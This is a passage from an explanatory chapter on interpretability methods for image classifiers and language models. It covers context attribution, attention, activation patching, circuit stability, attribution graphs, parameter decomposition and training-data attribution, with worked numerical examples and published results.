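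Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last row that untagged pictures don't reveal the problem. The scores clearly support this only for guided backpropagation, since the other methods produced fairly different maps for the two networks. However, a developer normally has no clean copy of the network to compare with. A map of an untagged picture also can't highlight a tag that isn't there. With the blurred background, every method performed poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

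They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The answers ranged from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). TCAV measures how much a network relies on concepts that the user names, such as stripes, and influence functions list the training pictures that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median answers:

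| Explanation shown | Normal model, cue not mentioned | Model relying on the cue, cue not mentioned | Model relying on the cue, cue mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the faulty model's rating by a point even when people hadn't been told about the cue, so the explanations weren't useless. But a median rating of 3 is not a rejection, and only the people who used TCAV and knew about the cue rejected the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common way to score how well different kinds of explanation detect unknown cues, and argues that some may be effective.

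When a developer already suspects a cue, Adebayo and colleagues recommend explaining pictures that contain it and computing the attributions for the class it is supposed to indicate. A more direct test, based on their definition of reliance, is to paste the tag onto pictures from other classes and count how many predictions change. This avoids the false alarms because it measures the network's decisions rather than relying on attribution maps.

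## Can a language model's answer be traced to its prompt and internal parts?

Unlike a credit model, a language model takes a text of any length and produces another text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose a loan officer asks a language model to summarize Alice's file, and the summary says that she has missed two payments. The officer may want to know which part of the file led to that statement, and a developer may want to know what happened inside the model.

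### Which output, and which input?

At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, based on the prompt and on everything it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) · p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) · …

Attribution methods explain a single number, which here could be, for example, the probability of the word "two", of the whole statement or of the whole summary. The words already written complicate attribution further, because they are both outputs of the model and inputs to its next step. An attribution for the word "payments" may give most of the credit to "has missed two", which makes "payments" very likely. That is correct, but it doesn't help the officer find the source of the claim in the file.

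*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) used Integrated Gradients to explain a model's answers to 120 factual questions. The tokens the model had already generated received 29% of the attribution, slightly more than the 25% that went to the question. Nguyen calls concluding from such a result that the prompt didn't matter the "self-attribution fallacy". To measure attribution to the prompt alone, an analyst can leave the generated tokens in the input but exclude them from the attribution. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the attribution for "noir" then moves from the preceding French words to "black".

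Nguyen wants researchers to state which score they explain, which output it belongs to, how the model generates text, what they hold fixed and which features can receive credit. These choices affect even the completeness check, which tests whether the attributions add up to the change in output. His model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks can change suddenly along the path from the baseline to the input, making the output jump. The slopes used to calculate the attributions don't include this jump, so the check fails. Holding the choice of subnetworks fixed made the gap between the attributions' total and the change in output much smaller.

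### Leaving out passages

Text has an advantage over tables because a document with a sentence missing is still a document. The simplest method deletes the sentences of Alice's file one at a time and measures how much the probability of the original statement falls each time. It has to score the original statement because a new summary might say something else entirely.

This *leave-one-out* method needs a run of the model for every sentence. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the effects from fewer runs:

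1. Keep a random set of sentences, giving each a 50% chance of staying in.
2. Run the model on the shortened text and record the log odds of the original statement.
3. Repeat this for several random sets.
4. Fit a linear model to the results with the lasso, and report one coefficient for each sentence.

This is close to LIME's procedure for text, but it gives no extra weight to versions near the original. In one example, an answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. An ordinary regression can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 results, but the lasso can if most of them are close to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depended on only a handful of sentences. In the Antarctica example, two sentences mattered, and their effects roughly added up.

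Effects don't always add up. Suppose the score is 1 when the remaining text supports the statement and 0 when it doesn't, and only two sentences are relevant. If we ignore the slight shrinking that the lasso causes, the two methods give these attributions:

| What the statement needs | Leave-one-out | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Either sentence | (0, 0) | (½, ½) |
| Both sentences | (1, 1) | (½, ½) |

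Leave-one-out misses a fact that appears twice in the file, because the model can still use the other copy. The linear fit finds both copies, but it gives the same coefficients when the model has to combine two different facts. The fit's error is equally large in both cases, so measuring it wouldn't tell them apart, but running the model with each sentence alone would.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sentences that led to a statement from sentences that support it. If Alice's file says "two payments due, none missed" and the model misreads this in its summary, a search for supporting sentences would find none, while ContextCite should point to the misread line. If the summary stays the same whichever part of the file is left out, the model may have drawn on its training instead. Chatbots' citations are usually meant to show support, so they don't show which passages the model used.

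Leave-one-out still takes a lot of compute on long documents. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces this by testing groups of sentences before single ones, and by using a smaller model to discard sentences that are unlikely to matter. Both shortcuts save time but lose some accuracy.

### Attention weights and relevance

Most language models are transformers, which move information between tokens through *attention*. Each attention head takes a weighted average of values computed from the tokens it can access, with weights that add up to 1. People have often presented these weights as an explanation of which tokens the model used.

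Like the coefficients of a linear model, these weights must be multiplied by values to give each contribution. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and reads the values 1 and 10 from them, the tokens contribute 0.9 and 1 to the output.

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights often correlated poorly with gradients, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that the alternative weights came from adjusting each example separately, so a trained model might never produce them. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one wrong. Both papers mainly concerned recurrent networks with a single layer of attention, whereas a modern transformer can have hundreds of heads across dozens of layers.

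*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) addresses the dispute over attention experimentally, evaluating attention by how well it predicts the effect of omitting a passage. It uses the effects of many omissions to learn how much each head's attention should count towards a passage's score. These learned weights carry over to new answers, whereas ContextCite has to fit a new linear model for each answer.

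Relevance propagation can also handle attention, but it needs a rule for the product of an attention weight and a value, since both depend on the input. One rule treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values. In the example above, the two tokens would receive 0.9 and 1 out of a total of 1.9. Another rule splits each product's relevance between the weight and the value, so some of it flows back to the tokens that determined where the head attended. The first rule is simpler, but it leaves out why the model attended to those tokens.

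Some evidence suggests that token importance rankings are unstable under small changes to the model. Caraker and colleagues made ten variants of DistilBERT, a small language model, by adding random noise to its attention weights. The variants' rankings of the tokens in a sentence had an average correlation of 0.64. They disagreed 40% of the time about whether "not" or "bad" mattered more, compared with 50% expected by chance. The noise stood in for retraining, and DistilBERT is far smaller than current models, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But "not" and "bad" affect the model's answer in combination, so ranking one above the other isn't very meaningful even in a single model.

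### Replacing one internal value

Researchers can test what an internal part contributes by changing its value while the model runs. *Activation patching* does this with two prompts. Suppose a model continues "The keys on the table" with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". A researcher runs the model on the first prompt but replaces one part's value with the value it had on the second. If the model now gives "is" a higher probability than "are", that part carried information about whether the noun was plural.

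Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the effect of a part as

effect = Y(x, m′) − Y(x, m).

Here x is the original prompt, m is the part's value on that prompt, m′ is its value on the altered prompt, and Y is the measured output, such as the score for "are" minus the score for "is". The altered prompt serves as a baseline, so the result depends on which altered prompt is used. Replacing "keys" with "key" tests the effect of grammatical number, but replacing it with "cups" does not, because both words are plural.

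Patching needs a separate run for every part, and a large model has an enormous number of parts. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

effect ≈ (m′ − m) · ∂Y/∂m.

This takes one forward run on each prompt and one backward pass. Like gradient times input, it assumes the slope is constant, in this case from m to m′.

Suppose the last step of a network computes our running example, m1·m2², with m1 = 3 and m2 = 1. The altered prompt sets m2 to 0, so the output falls from 3 to 0 and the true effect is −3. The slope in m2 is 6 at the original values, and multiplying it by the change in m2 gives an estimate of (0 − 1)·6 = −6, twice the true effect. Integrated Gradients averages the slope between the two values of m2, which gives a slope of 3 and the correct effect of −3. A widely used variant of attribution patching averages slopes in the same way.

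### Do different experiments find the same circuit?

Researchers usually repeat patching over many prompts and keep the connections with the largest average effects. The result is a *circuit*, a small part of the network that is supposed to account for one behaviour. Averaging matters because the same connection can have quite different effects on similar prompts. When Méloux and colleagues patched the connections of GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With the gradient approximation, it often exceeded the mean.

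They then repeatedly traced circuits for three simple grammatical and numerical tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one.

| What changed between runs | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Prompts drawn again, with replacement, from the same dataset | 0.56 |
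| A new dataset of the same kind | 0.79 |
| The same prompts, reworded | 0.80 |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72% of their connections. That is far from random, but a single circuit diagram doesn't show which connections would appear again in a second run. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

Changing the settings could make more difference than changing the prompts. On a task that asks for a year later than a given one, two groups of settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections in one of the Llama models. The circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086, when their sizes allowed a maximum of 0.36. Yet they reproduced the model about equally well, as their outputs differed from the model's on 19% and 20% of the prompts. So good performance doesn't show that a circuit is the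 only one that fits the behaviour.

The results for that model's other two tasks are harder to interpret because every circuit gave a different output from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Circuits that fail this often don't explain the behaviour, so differences between them are not surprising. Méloux and colleagues also point out that instability doesn't prove that several true circuits exist, because some of it could come from noise that more data or better approximations would remove.

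A circuit that matches the model on only one prompt is even weaker evidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) observes that the circuit could compute a very different function that happens to return the same value on that prompt. Adding more of the model's connections to the circuit can also worsen the match on that prompt for a while.

### Attribution graphs

Circuits made of neurons are hard to read because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a method that first translates the model into more readable units and then draws how they interact on one prompt. The drawing is an *attribution graph*. The method has five main steps:

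1. *Build a replacement model.* Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a block of neurons that processes each token position separately. The researchers train a substitute for these blocks, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to reproduce their outputs from units called features, few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to that layer's output and all later ones.
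2. *Freeze the attention.* For the chosen prompt, they copy the original model's attention weights and treat them as constants. They do the same with the numbers that the model uses to rescale its internal values.
3. *Add error terms.* Wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's, they add the difference as a fixed number. The corrected model then matches the original exactly on that prompt.
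4. *Compute the contributions.* With everything else fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum. The contribution of feature s to feature t is the activity of s times the weight of all the direct paths from s to t.
5. *Prune.* A full graph can have millions of connections, so an algorithm keeps the units with the most influence on the output.

As an example of step 4, suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2 from a "Texas" feature, 1.2 from a feature for naming a capital, 0.3 directly from the word "Dallas" and 0.5 from an error term. Its total input is 4, and the graph shows where all of it came from except the 0.5, because an error term has no inputs of its own.

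By default, pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the units and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. People then read examples of text that activate each remaining feature, label the feature, and group features that play the same role, which takes a lot of work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling and grouping with a language model, but its evaluation covered one model and 15 reference graphs.

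### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model might have worked out that the state was Texas, or simply associated Dallas with Austin.

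In the graph, one path went from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and then to features that promote "Austin". A second began at the word "capital" and activated features for naming a capital, which also promoted "Austin". A shortcut also went from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through the "Texas" features.

The researchers tested this reading on the original model by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely changed the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued the prompt with something other than a capital. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the "California" features. Replacing the "Texas" features with these made the model answer "Sacramento".

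The swap is the most convincing of these tests because it predicted a specific new answer. Suppression shows that a group of features can affect the output, but it doesn't measure how much they originally contributed, because pushing features below zero is a stronger change than removing them. The software also holds the model's internal values in place up to a chosen layer, so any effects before that layer match the graph by design. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's actual output.

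Predictions about the effect of suppressing features can also be wrong in the details. For the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final digit 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the final digits. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for the final digit 9 should have made it add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published examples as successes, but say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic released the tools for other models two months later, in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, has since published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind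 and EleutherAI.

### What the graph leaves out

When these graphs fail, a common reason is that they treat attention as fixed. In one test, a model was asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, and it correctly chose B. The graph traced the answer to features on the tokens after "(B)" in the question. It didn't show why the model chose 1945 over the other dates, because the model used attention to select that option. The relevance rule that treats attention weights as constants can't explain such a choice either.

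Error terms can also hide how the model reached its answer. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused, but nearly all the units on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to those words. Graphs also show only active features by default, so they miss cases where the important event was one feature keeping another inactive.

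The corrected replacement model matches the original exactly because error terms make up any difference, so the match doesn't reduce these problems. If a layer outputs 10 and the substitute outputs 4, the error term is 6. A useless substitute that always output 0 would match just as well, with an error term of 10. The match therefore guarantees only that the contributions add up, as completeness does for SHAP.

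*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an attribution graph primarily explains the replacement model. The graph explains the original model only if the two work in the same way, and matching outputs can't establish that. This last point is correct, and the method's developers say much the same, which is why they experiment on the original model.

In those experiments, the influence the graph showed between two features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier feature in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and in the original. The effects were similar in direction one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A graph is probably more reliable for a single link than for a long chain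 of links.

The method's design may hide some of the model's steps. For the unfinished analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", a version of the method with a separate substitute for each layer showed a chain of seven steps, all involving features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model strengthens the signal step by step.

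The largest replacement for an 18-layer research model, run without error terms or frozen attention, chose the same next token as the original on 50% of varied prompts. The original was correct but less than 80% confident on all of these prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7% match for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but on prompts from its own narrow set of tasks. The two figures aren't comparable, and a developer would need to measure the match on the kind of prompt they want to explain.

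### Does a graph hold for similar prompts?

An attribution graph is strictly local because its attention weights and error terms come from a single prompt. A graph for a prompt about Dallas doesn't show whether the model handles Houston in the same way.

The features may change from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but there was none. Several features promoted the word, each in some of the contexts. Two graphs can therefore represent the same explanation with different features, and whether the graphs count as the same depends on how a person has grouped those features.

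More recent work finds partial overlap. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how models build their internal representation of a concept and reported that graphs for different prompts shared a stable core of features. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied models that grade text, using circuits traced over sets of prompts. In one case, the circuits traced before and after the instruction was reworded overlapped by 75%. Circuits traced from two halves of the same data overlapped by only 65–70%, so rewording the instruction changed the circuit no more than changing the examples did. Random circuits would have overlapped by less than 5%.

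These results suggest that a circuit's broad outline often carries over while many of its connections don't, but they don't guarantee this for any single graph. A developer who wants to make a claim about all Texan cities should trace several of them, or at least repeat the swap of Texas for California on each.

### Splitting up the weights

*Parameter decomposition* works on the original model's weights rather than a replacement model. It looks for components that add up to those weights, only a few of which matter for any one input. A local explanation is then a list of the components the model needed for the prompt.

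Suppose a layer receives two numbers, a and b, and returns 2a and 3b. We can split its weights into one component that doubles a and another that triples b. When b is 0, the second component does nothing, so the explanation for that input needs only the first. Real networks don't divide so neatly. An algorithm has to learn the components, which it builds from simple pieces. Each piece responds to one pattern in a layer's input and adds one pattern to its output:

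W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here W is the layer's table of weights, each v is the pattern that a piece responds to, and each u is the pattern it adds. There can be more pieces than W has rows or columns.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) determine which pieces of a model are needed for an input by removing the others at random, wholly or partly. Testing different combinations matters because two supposedly unnecessary pieces might add +4 and −4 to the output. Removing both would change nothing, but removing only one would reveal that the model was using it. Their method recovered known mechanisms in toy models, and it needed less computation and was less sensitive to its settings than its predecessor.

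Removing pieces at random can miss a harmful combination. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore search for the combination that damages the output most and train the pieces to withstand it. In a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, they found that many pieces had a recognisable role and that some attention behaviour was spread over several heads. They also used the pieces to edit the model by hand, with predictable effects on how it predicts emotions.

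This method addresses two weaknesses of attribution graphs, because its pieces belong to the original model and it also covers attention. Bushnaq and colleagues also expect explanations that survive the worst removals to combine more safely into an account of the whole model. But a language model with 67 million parameters is very small, and no one has yet shown that the method works on models as large as the ones people use.

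### Tracing an answer to the training data

A model's weights come from training, so an explanation can also trace an answer to training examples. *Influence functions* estimate how the model's error on a particular answer would change if one example had counted slightly more in training. They compare the gradient of that error with the gradient of the error on the training example, after adjusting for the curvature of the training objective. The exact adjustment takes too much computation for a language model, so researchers use approximations or simpler measures of similarity. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings and shared words. Methods within a family largely agreed, but methods from different families weren't reliable substitutes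 for one another. Those based on shared words picked up superficial features of how a prompt was phrased. A developer who replaces influence functions with a quick text search may therefore get a different list of training examples.
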